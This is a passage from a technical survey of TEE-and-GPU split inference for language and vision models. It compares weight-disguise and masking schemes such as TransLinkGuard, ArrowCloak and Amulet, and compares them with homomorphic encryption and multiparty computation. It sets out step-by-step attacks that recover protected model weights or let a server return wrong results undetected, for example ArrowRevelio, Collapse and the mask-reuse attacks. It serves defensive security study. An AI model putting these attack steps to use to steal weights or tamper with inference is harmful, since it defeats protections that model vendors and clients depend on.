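TransLinkGuard needs the TEE only briefly in each transformer block. As Saini and colleagues describe it, the activations arrive in a secret order that matches the rows of the query, key and value weights, so the GPU gets the right results without the TEE's help. The output projection puts its results back into the secret order. In the feed-forward part, the activations reach the down projection in their normal order, but its rows are in another secret order. The TEE therefore masks the activations, shuffles them to match the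 rows and later removes the mask's effect. Without the TEE, a copy of the weights does not work as a model.

Zhou and colleagues prove that any combination of the four disguises, in any order and with any number of steps, is equivalent to the single form (*W* + *S* + *L*)*D*Π, where *L* is a low-rank mask. For example, two scalings amount to one scaling, and the sum of two low-rank masks is another low-rank mask. More steps can raise the rank or alter more weights, but they also increase the TEE's computation.

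### Matching columns with the public model

Permutation and scaling do not change the direction of each column. In the example, the TEE multiplies the column (1, 2) by 3 to get (3, 6), which points the same way.

Fine-tuning hardly changes the columns' directions either. Wang and colleagues measured the cosine distance between columns, which is 0 when they point in the same direction and 1 when they are perpendicular. A fine-tuned column was 0.0006 away from its counterpart in the public base model, but 0.80 from the next closest column and almost 1 from a random one.

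Their attack, ArrowMatch, uses this gap. Suppose the public model's columns are (1.1, 1.9) and (−1.9, 1.2), and the GPU holds the disguised columns (−4, 2) and (3, 6). The cosine similarity of (3, 6) is 0.998 with the first public column and 0.10 with the second, so it must be the first column. The attacker shrinks it to the length of its public counterpart, which gives about (0.98, 1.96), close to the true (1, 2). Finally, the attacker trains the assembled copy on data amounting to less than 1% of the original training set to correct the remaining errors in length.

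Wang and colleagues tested the attack on Soter, ShadowNet, TransLinkGuard, TSQP and a similar scheme called Tempo. The models were BERT, a vision transformer and two sizes of GPT-2. The baseline was a black-box attack, in which the thief fine-tunes the public model on the same data without using the disguised weights. Copies stolen with ArrowMatch were on average 1.67 times as accurate as black-box copies, compared with 1.70 times when the weights were not disguised, so the disguises gave almost no protection. TSQP's training against similarity did not protect it, probably because a model that moves too far from its public base loses the abilities it inherited.

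In *LoRO*, Xiong, Sun and colleagues (2025) also found a statistical weakness in the earlier schemes and proposed their low-rank mask to fix it. *LoRO* reports a stealing accuracy of 0.94 times its baseline, compared with at least 3.37 times for earlier methods. The method's average latency was 1.49 times that of its reference, presumably unprotected inference, while running everything in the TEE took 112 times as long.

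### ArrowCloak and its shared mask

Wang and colleagues' defence, ArrowCloak, changes the directions of a layer's weight columns. The TEE adds up the columns with secret coefficients to get one mask vector *v*. It then multiplies each column by a secret number, adds a secret multiple of *v* and shuffles the columns. To remove the mask, the TEE needs only the product *Xv*, which takes one multiplication per input.

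In their tests, the ArrowMatch attack did only about 10% better against ArrowCloak than against a model entirely inside the TEE. On an SGX machine, inference with ArrowCloak was 2.83 times as fast as with the whole model in the enclave. Wang and colleagues also argued that recovering the weights amounts to Learning with Errors, the problem of solving linear equations in modular arithmetic when each equation contains a small random error. Cryptographers believe this problem is hard and base many encryption schemes on it.

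Liu, Ouyang and colleagues showed in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (August 2026) that the argument fails. Wang and colleagues had rewritten ArrowCloak's equations in the form of Learning with Errors, but an easy problem can have the same form as a hard one, so a proof would have to show that anyone who can break ArrowCloak can also solve Learning with Errors. In addition, rounding both factors to whole numbers scales their product twice, so the claimed equation no longer holds. Learning with Errors also requires coefficients that are uniformly random and independent of the errors, but in ArrowCloak both come from the same private weights.

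A flawed proof does not necessarily mean a weak scheme, but Liu and colleagues also broke ArrowCloak in practice. All of a layer's masks point in the same direction. If that direction happened to be the third coordinate, the masks would change only the third number in each column, and an attacker could compare the columns by their other numbers. For any other direction, the attacker can rotate the coordinates first. The attack, ArrowRevelio, works in four steps:

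1. It finds the shared direction with singular value decomposition, a standard method for finding the directions in which a matrix's columns vary most. The masks are so large that their direction dominates.
2. It removes this direction from both the disguised and the public columns.
3. It pairs the remaining parts of the columns by direction, using each column exactly once.
4. For each pair, it estimates the scaling and the multiple of the mask, and undoes both.

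The attack needs only the disguised weights and the public base model, and it works without querying the victim model. Liu and colleagues measured the error in the estimated mask direction for three models and found it was at most 0.032 degrees. Across six combinations of model and task, the attack put 99.92 to 100% of the columns in the right place. The reconstructed classifiers gave the same answer as the originals on 94.4 to 99.5% of inputs. The whole attack took under 12 seconds for BERT.

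Wang and colleagues' hardness argument did little to protect BERT's weights. It required the differences between private and public weights to follow a normal distribution with a large enough spread. All 73 protected layers of BERT met both conditions, but the attack still recovered every column's position.

#### The price of a stronger mask

ArrowCloak could use more than one mask direction. Liu and colleagues tried this on BERT with a two-class sentiment task. The last column compares the TEE's work on the masks with the work of computing every protected product itself:

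| Rank of the mask | Columns in the right place | Same answer as the original | TEE's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 99.5% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 100% | 95.5% | 12.5% |
| 128 | 100% | 90.0% | 25% |
| 256 | 100% | 74.4% | 50% |
| 512 | 99.98% | 48.1% | 100% |

At rank 512, the stolen model is no better than guessing, but the disguise is again the dense matrix *R*, so the TEE does as much arithmetic as it would without the GPU. *SLIM* (Wang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes the field's secure schemes as having high overhead, because they exchange data with the TEE so often, and its efficient schemes as insecure.

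### Collapse, an attack on the whole family

In September 2026, Zhou and colleagues published Collapse, an attack on the general form (*W* + *S* + *L*)*D*Π. No part of this form hides the directions of the weight columns well. The permutation Π and the scaling *D* leave the directions unchanged. The sparse mask *S* leaves almost all of a column's entries unchanged. If the mask *L* has rank 2, it affects only two dimensions, so a column with 768 entries remains exposed in the other 766.

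Collapse also exploits the practice of changing the keys from time to time, which Wang and colleagues, among others, recommend to improve security. Each new key gives the attacker another disguised version of the same weights, and Collapse compares at least four of them.

The attack begins by working out which columns in the two masked versions correspond. Suppose the masks have rank 2, and the attacker takes 32 columns from each version. If both sets come from the same 32 original columns, the 64 columns contain only 36 independent directions, 32 from the weights and two from each version's mask. Each column in the second set that has no counterpart in the first adds one more. By swapping columns and counting again, the attacker can pair them all.

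Next, the attacker identifies the mask directions, which different groups of columns share, and removes the masks. Then, much as in ArrowMatch, the attacker matches the columns with the public model, replaces altered-looking entries with the public values, and fine-tunes the copy on at most 1% of the training data. On BERT, each stage recovered over 99% of its target.

Zhou and colleagues tested Collapse on ten combinations of model and task. The table gives the average accuracy of the stolen copies:

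| Scheme | Fine-tuning the disguised weights directly | Collapse |
|---|---|---|
| NNSplitter | 39.6% | 90.5% |
| TransLinkGuard | 41.0% | 90.6% |
| TSQP | 40.5% | 90.5% |
| LoRO | 41.1% | 90.6% |
| ArrowCloak | 41.0% | 90.3% |
| All four disguises together | 39.7% | 90.0% |

A black-box thief reached 62.5%, and a thief with the unprotected weights reached 91.1%. The schemes looked safe partly because several earlier papers tested their disguises by fine-tuning the disguised weights as they were. As the first column shows, that works even worse than ignoring the weights.

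The tests used classification tasks and models of at most 1.5 billion weights, so they do not show how well a stolen chatbot would write. Each case in the table also comes from a single run. But the result hardly varies between schemes, and it agrees with the independent break of ArrowCloak.

Both attacks need the right public base model. When Liu and colleagues used a GPT-2 that someone else had trained from scratch, they placed only 0.09% of the columns correctly. The right model produces much clearer matches, so an attacker can identify it by comparing candidates. A vendor that trained its own model from scratch would be safer from these attacks, but not from Saini and colleagues' attack on reused masks, which needs no public model.

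### Mixing columns and rows

Zhou and colleagues propose two further disguises that do change the directions. In sparse mixing, each column that the GPU receives combines two original ones. For the example layer, the TEE could send the sum of the two columns, (−1, 3), and twice the first plus three times the second, (−4, 7). For the input (2, 1), the GPU returns (1, −1). The TEE then recovers the original outputs as 3 × 1 − (−1) = 4 and −1 − 2 × 1 = −3, which takes only a few operations per output.

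The other disguise also mixes the rows of the weights, so the TEE has to mix the input in a matching way before sending it to the GPU.

With both disguises added to the original four, copies stolen with Collapse had an average accuracy of 62.2%, about the same as black-box copies, but results varied widely. For one Qwen model on the sentiment task, the stolen copy reached 66.9%, compared with 51.2% for the black-box copy. For the vision transformer, it reached only 53.4%, compared with 68.4%. Low results like this do not make up for the high ones, because a thief can ignore the disguised weights and use a black-box copy instead. Taking the better copy in each of the nine cases would give an average of about 65.6%, though with such small differences some of this gain may be chance.

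Zhou and colleagues did not adapt the Collapse attack to the new disguises, and they explicitly claim no general security for them. An adapted attack could plausibly defeat column mixing alone, because a mixed column still resembles the two public columns it was made from, and 768 columns form only about 295,000 pairs, which a computer can try quickly. Mixing the rows as well makes the comparison harder, but nobody has shown that this is enough to prevent the attack.

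With the extended disguises, one BERT block took 903 milliseconds, compared with 923 for ArrowCloak. The GPU's calculations took about 5 milliseconds of this, and the rest was spent disguising data, moving it and recovering the results. The prototype ran Python in the enclave and sent data through sockets, so a better implementation could be much faster.

### Amulet leaves the disguise on

All these schemes remove the disguise after a layer or a few layers, so the TEE must undo it often and with little computation. *Amulet*, published in December 2025, keeps the disguise until the end of the network. Once, before inference, the TEE multiplies each layer's weights on both sides by secret dense matrices. For an input *X*, it sends the GPU *PXQ*, where *P* and *Q* are secret matrices. The layer's disguised weights are *Q*⁻¹*WS*, so *Q* cancels and the GPU gets *P*(*XW*)*S*. The next layer's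 weights begin with *S*⁻¹, which cancels *S*. During inference, the TEE handles only the input and the final output.

In the example, with *P* left out, let *Q* have the rows (1, 1) and (1, 2), and *S* the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). The GPU receives (3, 4) as the input and weights with the rows (0, −5) and (1, 4). It returns (4, 1), which is the true output (4, −3) multiplied by *S*.

Attention needs specially chosen matrices because of softmax. Amulet multiplies on the left by a permutation matrix π, which shuffles the tokens. It also multiplies the queries and keys by secret matrices that cancel when the GPU multiplies the two together, so the GPU gets the real scores with their rows and columns shuffled. Softmax treats each row separately, so it produces the correct attention weights in shuffled order. The values are shuffled the same way, so each weight still applies to the right value.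 This adds no work during inference.

The formula does not cover text generators, which ignore the scores for later tokens. The GPU would need instructions on which scores to ignore, and the number of scores left in each row would reveal the position of that row's token.

Activation functions require more computation. For ReLU, the GPU replaces the dense disguise with a shuffled one, in which each activation appears as several positive multiples of itself. ReLU either keeps all the multiples of a number or removes them all, so the GPU can apply it and then restore the dense disguise. This takes four extra matrix multiplications. GELU, a smoother function, does not preserve multiples in this way, so one of the copies has to be the activation itself.

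On a laptop with SGX and an Nvidia RTX 2070 Super, inference with Amulet took 2.8 to 4.8 times as long as on the unprotected GPU, and about 2.9 times as long for all sizes of GPT-2. The image classifiers could also run entirely in the enclave, but Amulet ran them 8 to 9 times as fast. Disguising the models increased their size from 43 to 56 MB for ResNet-18 and from 90 to 266 MB for ResNet-50.

Amulet also needs fresh random matrices for every inference and prepares them in advance. Preparing them took 0.72 seconds for the smallest GPT-2. That is acceptable for classifying a sentence, but a chatbot runs the model once for every token it generates, so it would need new matrices each time.

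The disguised weights in *Amulet* can leak information about the real ones, although the paper presents a proof that they reveal none. The proof considers one layer at a time and assumes independent secret matrices, but a transformer adds the input of each attention block to its output, so both must carry the same secret matrix *N*. An attacker can multiply the disguised value weights by the disguised output weights. The matrices between them cancel, which leaves *N*⁻¹(*W*ᵥ*W*ₒ)*N*, where *W*ᵥ and *W*ₒ are the real value and output weights. This product has the same eigenvalues (numbers characteristic of a matrix) as *W*ᵥ*W*ₒ. An attacker could compare them with those of public models to identify the base model, and might then use its weights to set up linear equations for *N*. *Amulet* does not test such an attack. It compares the statistical distributions of the disguised and original weights,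 but that comparison would not reveal this leak.

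## Supplying fresh masks, and what happens when they are reused

Every activation the TEE masks needs its own mask and correction. Adding the mask takes little work, but the correction takes as many multiplications as the layer itself, which is *mn* for a layer with *m* inputs and *n* outputs. Batan Arachchige and colleagues point out that the TEE can't hand this work to the GPU, because the GPU would then have the mask. Hiding the mask under a second mask wouldn't help, since the second mask would need a correction too.

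Preparing corrections in advance moves the work to idle time but does not reduce it. Suppose an enclave takes one second to run VGG16 on an image without a GPU. The linear layers take about 0.985 seconds of that, so preparing the corrections for one image takes about as long. Slalom's online phase, which is 13 times as fast as the enclave alone, adds 0.077 seconds, bringing the total to 1.06 seconds. Under a steady stream of requests, the enclave would process about 6% fewer images with masking than if it ran the whole network itself, even before counting the time to encrypt the corrections.

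If all the requests came within a short period each day, the same enclave could spend 22 hours preparing and then answer them in under two hours, given enough storage. Tramèr and Boneh consider the two-stage approach viable when data comes at irregular intervals but needs fast processing once it arrives.

### Preparing corrections in batches

Saini and colleagues divide the time for one fresh correction into two parts:

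*mn* × (*b*/*B* + 2/*F*)

The first part is the time to copy the weights into the TEE, where *b* is the number of bytes per weight and *B* is the memory bandwidth. The second is the time to do the arithmetic, where *F* is the number of operations the processor performs per second. If the TEE prepares many masks together, it copies the weights only once for all of them, but the arithmetic for each mask stays the same.

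Llama-3 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, has about 7 billion weights in the linear layers of its 32 blocks. Chen and colleagues give figures for a server processor that can read 500 GB a second from memory and perform 1.2 trillion operations a second. That processor would take 56 milliseconds to read the weights at four bytes each, and 12 milliseconds to do the arithmetic for one token. Preparing corrections for one token at a time would therefore limit the system to about 15 tokens a second, and preparing them in large batches would raise the limit to about 86. Both limits are optimistic, because arithmetic modulo a prime is slower than ordinary arithmetic. Even at 86 tokens a second, a GPU with 120 times the processor's computing power would be almost idle.

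Batching helps most when the model generates one answer for one user. Each token then depends on the one before, so a TEE working alone has to reread all the weights for every token. Corrections don't depend on the text, so the TEE can prepare them for thousands of future tokens at once. Splitting can therefore increase speed even under steady load. The advantage disappears for long prompts or many simultaneous users, because a TEE working alone can then also apply each weight it reads to many tokens.

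### Storage for a language model

The space that single-use masks would take up in Llama-3 8B follows from the sizes of its layers. This calculation assumes that the TEE masks every linear layer in a block and that projections with the same input share a mask:

| Projections | Numbers in the mask | Numbers in the corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Query, key and value | 4,096 | 6,144 |
| Output | 4,096 | 4,096 |
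| Gate and up | 4,096 | 28,672 |
| Down | 14,336 | 4,096 |
| One block | 26,624 | 43,008 |
| All 32 blocks | 851,968 | 1,376,256 |
| Size at four bytes per number | 3.4 MB | 5.5 MB |

Each token therefore needs 5.5 MB of corrections if the TEE regenerates the masks from a seed, or 8.9 MB in total if it stores the masks too. The language head adds 0.5 MB for each token the model generates. A 6,000-token prompt would use 33 GB of corrections. One terabyte would last about 180,000 tokens, and the processor would need over half an hour to fill it at 86 tokens a second.

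Keeping this store inside the TEE takes a lot of protected memory. If the store is outside, the TEE has to decrypt a correction after every linear operation, which is one reason Hashemi and colleagues give for avoiding corrections altogether. Batan Arachchige and colleagues suggest a separate process that continuously generates masks and corrections, encrypts them, and writes them to disk. On a busy server, that process would compete with inference for the TEE's time.

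The TEE must also keep a reliable record of which masks it has used. If the server's owner could restart the TEE from an old saved state, it might reuse those masks for new data.

### Recombining a small set of masks

A shortcut avoids most of this work and storage. When the TEE starts, it draws a small number *K* of secret vectors, *n*₁ to *n*ₖ, and computes the correction for each. Whenever it needs a mask, it draws *K* random coefficients, multiplies each stored vector by one of them and adds up the results. Because the layer is linear, combining the stored corrections with the same coefficients gives the right correction for the new mask.

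Saini and colleagues measured the difference for a scheme like TransLinkGuard, which shuffles a vendor's weights and masks only the input of each block's down projection. They ran Llama-3 8B with an SGX enclave on an Intel Xeon Silver 4309Y and an Nvidia A100 GPU:

| Measurement | Fresh corrections | Small stored set |
|---|---|---|
| Time per correction | Over 70 milliseconds | 0.23 milliseconds |
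| Time to the first token, 128-token prompt | 187 seconds | 3.61 seconds |
| Tokens per second, batch of 8 | 0.5 | 18.6 |

With *K* = 10, the stored set takes up about 0.7 MB per layer, while the down projection's weights take up 224 MB as 32-bit integers. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion weights, a fresh correction would take nearly a second per layer, or about two minutes per token across its 126 layers. Saini and colleagues give a figure of up to 32 seconds per token, which assumes 32 layers.

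They conclude that designers practically have to use a stored set to run fast enough. Their measurements overstate this problem for a powerful server, because their enclave code used a single thread. At the rates given by Chen and colleagues, a whole server processor would take about 0.6 milliseconds for one such correction, or 18 milliseconds per token for all 32 layers. But vendors who want to hide their weights often ship models to phones, cars and robots, whose processors are much weaker.

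### Why recombined masks leak

A one-time pad requires every possible vector to be an equally likely mask. Combinations of ten vectors don't meet this requirement, because they make up only a tiny part of a space with 14,336 dimensions. The TEE will still practically never use the same mask twice, since Saini and colleagues work modulo the prime 2³¹ − 1, where ten coefficients give about 2³¹⁰ different masks.

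In an example with *K* = 1 and arithmetic modulo 11, the stored vector is (1, 2, 3) and every mask is a random multiple of it. The server's owner poses as a client and sends the same input twice. The two masked activations differ only in their masks, so subtracting one from the other leaves a multiple of the stored vector, say (4, 8, 1). The owner learns from this that in every mask the second number is twice the first and the third is three times the first.

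Now a real client's activation, (2, 1, 5), needs masking. The TEE multiplies the stored vector by 6 to get the mask (6, 1, 7) and sends (8, 2, 1) to the GPU. The owner makes two calculations:

- The second number minus twice the first is 2 − 16 = −14, or 8 modulo 11.
- The third number minus three times the first is 1 − 24 = −23, or 10 modulo 11.

The mask cancels in both. The real activation gives the same results, since 1 − 4 = −3, which is 8 modulo 11, and 5 − 6 = −1, which is 10. A one-time pad would leave all 1,331 activations possible, but here only 11 remain.

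With *K* stored vectors, the masks lie in a *K*-dimensional subspace. An observer who has collected *K* independent masks, or differences between masks, can determine the whole subspace and calculate combinations of the activation's entries that no mask affects. A vector of 14,336 numbers with *K* = 10 has 14,326 independent combinations of this kind.

Combining stored vectors with random coefficients does not let the TEE safely make more masks than it has stored vectors. If it makes only *K* masks from *K* stored vectors, the masks are almost certainly linearly independent and each activation stays hidden, but using each stored vector once would work just as well. Starting with mask *K* + 1, the masks are linearly dependent and information leaks.

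*Slalom at the Carnival*, by Bruhns and colleagues, has the same weakness. In their scheme, the server itself prepares a set of vectors and their products with the weights, and the trusted side's only secret is which of these vectors it adds together. *Maverick* shows that the server can recover projections of the client's data, meaning certain weighted sums of its entries. The server doesn't have to learn the subspace because it already knows the vectors. With a language model, these sums could reveal the prompt, because the server could compute the same sums for the first-layer input of every token in the vocabulary and look for matches.

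### Recovering shuffled weights

*TransLinkGuard* (2024) specifies a one-time pad for the data that passes between the TEE and the GPU. Saini and colleagues attack a version that reuses a small stored set of masks, so their result applies to TransLinkGuard only if an implementation does the same.

The owner of the device controls the GPU, and so can send the TEE any vector in place of the down projection's input and see the masked, shuffled result. The attack works as follows:

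1. The attacker sends a vector of zeros slightly more than *K* times. The TEE returns the masks alone, in shuffled order.
2. From these, the attacker works out the subspace of the shuffled masks and a filter that turns everything in it to zero.
3. The attacker sends a vector with a 1 in the first position and zeros elsewhere, and applies the filter to the answer. What is left shows where the 1 ended up.
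4. The attacker repeats this for every other position.

Suppose the shuffled masks are the multiples of (1, 2, 3) from the earlier example, and the TEE returns (5, 0, 4) in the third step. The second number minus twice the first is −10, or 1 modulo 11, and the third minus three times the first is −11, or 0. A 1 in the second position gives these two results. A 1 in the first position would have given −2 and −3, and a 1 in the third would have given 0 and 1. The secret order therefore moves the first entry to the second position.

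With the order known, the attacker can put the down projection's weights back in their proper places. The same method then reveals the order that protects the next block's weights, and the attacker continues block by block. Saini and colleagues timed the recovery of one layer's secret order in a simulation of the protocol with *K* = 10:

| Model | Length of the shuffled vector | Time for one layer |
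|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 14,336 | 6.2 minutes |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21,504 | 14.3 minutes |
| Llama-3 70B | 28,672 | 25.4 minutes |
| Llama-3.1 405B | 53,248 | 100.7 minutes |

At 6.2 minutes each, the 32 layers of Llama-3 8B would take a little over three hours. The program used one thread, and most of the work would be easy to divide among several. The result is an exact copy of the model. It scored 82.34% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the same score as the original. Without the TEE, it generated 240 tokens a second, compared with 18 for the protected version.

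A TEE could check for suspicious inputs, such as repeated vectors of zeros, and end the session. Saini and colleagues did not analyse such defences, but say the underlying flaw would remain. An attacker could probably avoid detection by using ordinary activations. Sending the same activation several times reveals the differences between masks, and changing one entry has much the same effect as sending a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere.

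### Telling test inputs from real ones

The known-answer checks in Soter and TSQP have a similar weakness, although these checks protect the correctness of results rather than a secret. The TEE makes each test input by combining ten stored inputs, so all the tests lie in a ten-dimensional subspace. The attacker can't ask for a test input on its own, because the TEE always mixes the tests with real activations.

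The attacker instead records everything the TEE sends during slightly more than ten inferences, then repeats this for another group of inferences. Each recording contains enough test inputs to span the whole test subspace. The real activations come from unrelated inputs, and with so few recorded in a space of thousands of dimensions, those from one group almost certainly don't overlap with those from the other. The spans of the two recordings therefore share only the test subspace, which the attacker finds by solving a system of linear equations.

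From then on, the attacker checks whether each arriving vector lies in the test subspace. If it does, the GPU computes the correct answer. If not, the vector is real data, and the GPU can return any result the attacker chooses without failing a test.

Saini and colleagues tested this attack on simulated activations drawn from a normal distribution. Real activations resemble one another more, but the attack would fail only if activations from different inputs had exact linear relationships, which is unlikely with thousands of rounded numbers.

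### Countermeasures

Keeping *K* secret doesn't help against either attack, because an attacker can find it by collecting masks. The number of independent masks rises to *K* and then stops. With Soter's mixed data, the number keeps rising, but more slowly once the tests stop adding to it.

Saini and colleagues also tried building each mask or test input from a random subset of the stored vectors. These masks and inputs still lie in the same subspace, so the attacker needed more samples but again succeeded every time. Storing more vectors made the attack on the shuffled weights take longer, in proportion to *K*, but did not lower its success rate. In the basic version of both attacks, the success rate jumped from 0 to 100% once the attacker had *K* independent samples.

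A large enough *K* would make the masks secure, but the shortcut would then save no computation. Making a mask and its correction from *K* stored pairs takes *K*(*m* + *n*) multiplications, while computing a fresh correction takes *mn*. For the down projection in Llama-3 8B, the two counts are equal when *K* is about 3,200, which covers less than a quarter of the 14,336 input dimensions. Every layer size has this problem, because the break-even *K*, *mn*/(*m* + *n*), is always smaller than *m*.

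### Designs that are not affected

Slalom and SpliTEE use each mask and correction only once, so these attacks don't work against them. ShadowNet and SLIP, another scheme for protecting a vendor's model, also subtract precomputed corrections, and are safe from these attacks as long as the corrections are never reused or recombined. DarKnight needs no stored corrections.

Freivalds' check is also unaffected, even though Slalom reuses the check's secret vector, because that vector never leaves the enclave. A system like Soter could therefore use Freivalds' check instead of test inputs for its linear operations.

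For models on customers' devices, Saini and colleagues suggest that a trusted server could send single-use corrections over the network, though the device would then depend on its connection. If the TEE masks only the down projections of Llama-3 8B and generates the masks from a seed it shares with the server, each token requires about 0.5 MB of corrections. A 100-megabit-per-second connection could supply corrections for about 24 tokens a second. The vendor's server would also have to do over a quarter of the multiplications in the model's blocks for every token, so running the whole model there might be simpler.

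A device that is idle for much of the day could instead prepare its own corrections, as Slalom does, though Saini and colleagues did not test this. Even at their slow rate of 70 milliseconds per layer, the device could prepare corrections for almost 13,000 tokens in eight idle hours, and these would take up less than 7 GB of ordinary storage.

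## Compared with purely cryptographic private inference

Homomorphic encryption and secure multiparty computation, the two main cryptographic techniques, can hide a client's data from a server without trusted hardware. The client then doesn't have to trust a chip maker or worry about who has physical access to the server. But a purely cryptographic system must protect every operation in the network, including the non-linear functions, which a TEE can compute directly on unencrypted values.

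### Computing on encrypted numbers

With homomorphic encryption, the client encrypts its input, the server runs the network on the encrypted values (ciphertexts), and only the client can decrypt the answer.

A toy version resembles masking. Suppose the arithmetic is modulo 11 and the client's secret key is 3. To encrypt a number *m*, the client draws a random *a* and sends the pair (*a*, 3*a* + *m*). The input (2, 1) from the earlier examples might become the pairs (5, 6) and (9, 6), since 3 × 5 + 2 = 17 and 3 × 9 + 1 = 28, which are both 6 modulo 11. To compute the layer's first output, which is the first input plus twice the second, the server adds the first pair to twice the second pair and gets (23, 18), or (1, 7) modulo 11. The client decrypts this by subtracting 3 × 1 from 7 and gets 4, the correct output.

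Here 3*a* is the mask. The server processes *a* along with the masked number, so the client can compute the correction with one multiplication by its key, and nobody has to prepare corrections in advance. The toy version is insecure because anyone who knew one of the encrypted numbers could work out the key. Real schemes use very long keys and add a small random error to each ciphertext, so finding the key means solving a version of Learning with Errors.

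The errors in a ciphertext grow as the server computes on it. *Practical and Private Hybrid ML Inference with Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) explains that the ciphertext becomes too noisy to decrypt after a limited number of operations. The server has to refresh it before then with a slow procedure called bootstrapping.

Recent encrypted language models mostly use CKKS, a scheme for approximate arithmetic that packs many numbers into one ciphertext. The open-source system Themis (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) runs Llama-3 8B on encrypted prompts, using ciphertexts that can hold 32,768 numbers. With its settings, a ciphertext takes up about 36 MB at its largest, while the same numbers unencrypted would normally fit in 64 KB.

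CKKS can add and multiply but cannot directly compute exponentials, divisions or square roots. The server replaces these with polynomials, which are accurate only within a chosen range. A wider range or a smaller error requires a higher-degree polynomial, which takes more multiplications. Fan and colleagues measured the ranges on sample texts and added a 20% margin, so values outside the range are unlikely but still possible. They reduced the average degree of the polynomials for SiLU from 64 to 23 by testing how much error the model tolerates.

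To compute softmax, the server first shrinks the scores so that a simple polynomial can compute their exponentials. It then needs several rounds of squaring the results and dividing them by their sum. Each round has the same effect as doubling the scores. For example, the scores 0.5 and 1 give shares of about 38% and 62%. Squaring these and dividing by the sum of the squares gives 27% and 73%, the correct shares for scores of 1 and 2.

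### How fast encrypted language models run

Fan and colleagues ran all 32 blocks of Llama-3 8B on a 128-token prompt in 366 seconds, using one Nvidia H100 GPU and 59 GB of its memory. Their version of an earlier method took 1,652 seconds on the same hardware. Much of the gain came from converting the weights less often into the form CKKS needs. In the first block, this conversion fell from 30 seconds to about one, and the total time spent on the weight layers fell from 41 seconds to 5.3.

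If the first block is typical, the weight layers still take almost half of the total time, and multiplying encrypted values by each other takes another 7%. The rest goes to non-linear functions, bootstrapping and rearranging data.

Generating text is slower still, because a single token leaves much of each ciphertext's capacity unused. *ROSETTA* (Yu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) combines CKKS with TFHE, a scheme that handles one number at a time but can look up any function in a table while refreshing the ciphertext. TFHE suits the division in softmax, which needs only one reciprocal per row of scores. For a row of 1,024 scores on a CPU, softmax took 44 seconds with CKKS alone, 58 seconds with all its non-linear steps in TFHE, and 22 seconds with the exponentials in CKKS and the reciprocal in TFHE.

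For Llama-3 8B with 512 tokens of context, Yu and colleagues report 5.2 minutes on an Nvidia A100 GPU and 2.3 hours on a CPU, apparently for a single token. They added up the times of individual modules to get these totals. At the GPU's rate, a 100-token answer would take almost nine hours. The approximations raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, by only 1.6%.

*SoK: Private LLM Inference using Approximate Homomorphic Encryption* (Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 20 CKKS systems and found encrypted inference roughly 10,000 times slower than ordinary inference. Only a fifth of the systems both ran an unmodified standard model and kept the entire prompt encrypted.

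### Dividing the data between two parties

In secure multiparty computation, two or more parties each hold a random-looking share of every secret number. The parties can be the client and the server, or two servers whose owners do not collude.

Suppose two servers hold the input (2, 1) as the shares (9, 5) and (4, 7), which sum to the input modulo 11. For the layer's first output, one server computes 9 + 2 × 5 = 19, which is 8 modulo 11, and the other computes 4 + 2 × 7 = 18, which is 7. These results add up to 15, which reduces to the correct output, 4. The servers don't need to communicate during this computation because both have the weights. If the weights are secret too, the servers must exchange masked values, much as in Goten.

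Non-linear functions cause most of the traffic in many of these systems. Neither server can determine from its own share whether a number is negative, so they cannot apply ReLU separately. A standard solution, Yao's garbled circuits, turns the function into a circuit of logical operations on single bits, and one server sends the other an encrypted description of the whole circuit. *Accelerating 2PC-based ML with Limited Trusted Hardware* (Nawaz, Gulati et al.) found that earlier two-server systems transferred over 6 GB to classify one image with ResNet-32. Transferring that much data takes at least 48 seconds over a 1 Gbps connection.

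Many systems therefore use homomorphic encryption for the linear layers and multiparty computation for the rest. This avoids polynomial approximations, but converting between the two forms adds considerable traffic (Xu, Lu and colleagues, *Breaking the Layer Barrier*, 2025). The linear layers can still take most of the running time, as they did in *EncFormer* (2026), a hybrid system tested with A100 GPUs over a simulated or real long-distance connection, where they took more than 75%.

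*General Linear-Layer Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving Transformer Inference* (Yang, Liu and Yao, 2026) proposes a method for linear layers that is close to Slalom's but uses encryption instead of a TEE. Before the input arrives, the client sends an encrypted mask and the server multiplies it by the weights. The client decrypts the result, which is the correction plus a random matrix that hides the weights. Once the client has its input, it sends only the masked version, which the server can multiply at normal speed. The slow encrypted multiplication still has to happen beforehand, and Yang and colleagues have so far calculated the savings but not measured them.

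### The gap between cryptography and a TEE

In 2018, Tramèr and Boneh compared their enclave with Gazelle, a hybrid of homomorphic encryption and multiparty computation. Gazelle needed 3.5 seconds and 300 MB of traffic to classify one 3 KB CIFAR-10 image with an eight-layer network. The enclave classified 450 images a second on a single thread, making it about 1,600 times as fast.

Encrypted systems can now run models with billions of weights, but a TEE is still much faster. The server processor that Chen and colleagues describe could do the arithmetic for a 128-token prompt in Llama-3 8B's weight layers in about 1.5 seconds. Fan and colleagues' encrypted system takes 366 seconds, about 240 times as long. To generate one token, the processor mainly has to read the weights, which takes 56 milliseconds at four bytes per weight. Yu and colleagues' encrypted system takes 5.2 minutes, over 5,000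 times as long.

These estimates favour the TEE by assuming that the processor runs at full speed, but they also favour the encrypted systems by comparing a CPU with a data-centre GPU. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) calls TEEs the "only pragmatic solution for protecting LLM inference", and the newer results do not change that for anyone who needs an answer within seconds.

Splitting the computation is faster, but the client must trust the chip maker and the chip's physical security. Nawaz and colleagues warn that the designer or someone in the supply chain could build in a backdoor, and an attacker with access to the machine can tap its memory bus. With homomorphic encryption, neither attack would expose the client's data, because the server never has the key.

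Encryption alone does not guarantee a correct answer. Fan et al. and Yu et al. both assume an honest-but-curious server. A dishonest server could run a smaller model on the ciphertexts, and the client would decrypt a plausible but wrong answer. Slalom's enclave would detect the same substitution on the untrusted GPU.

### Proofs of correct inference

A server can also prove that it ran the right model. SafetyNets did this for small networks in 2017, and later systems use more general proofs that can cover non-linear functions and hide the weights. The server first commits to the weights. For each answer, it writes the computation as a large system of equations and proves that it knows values that satisfy every equation.

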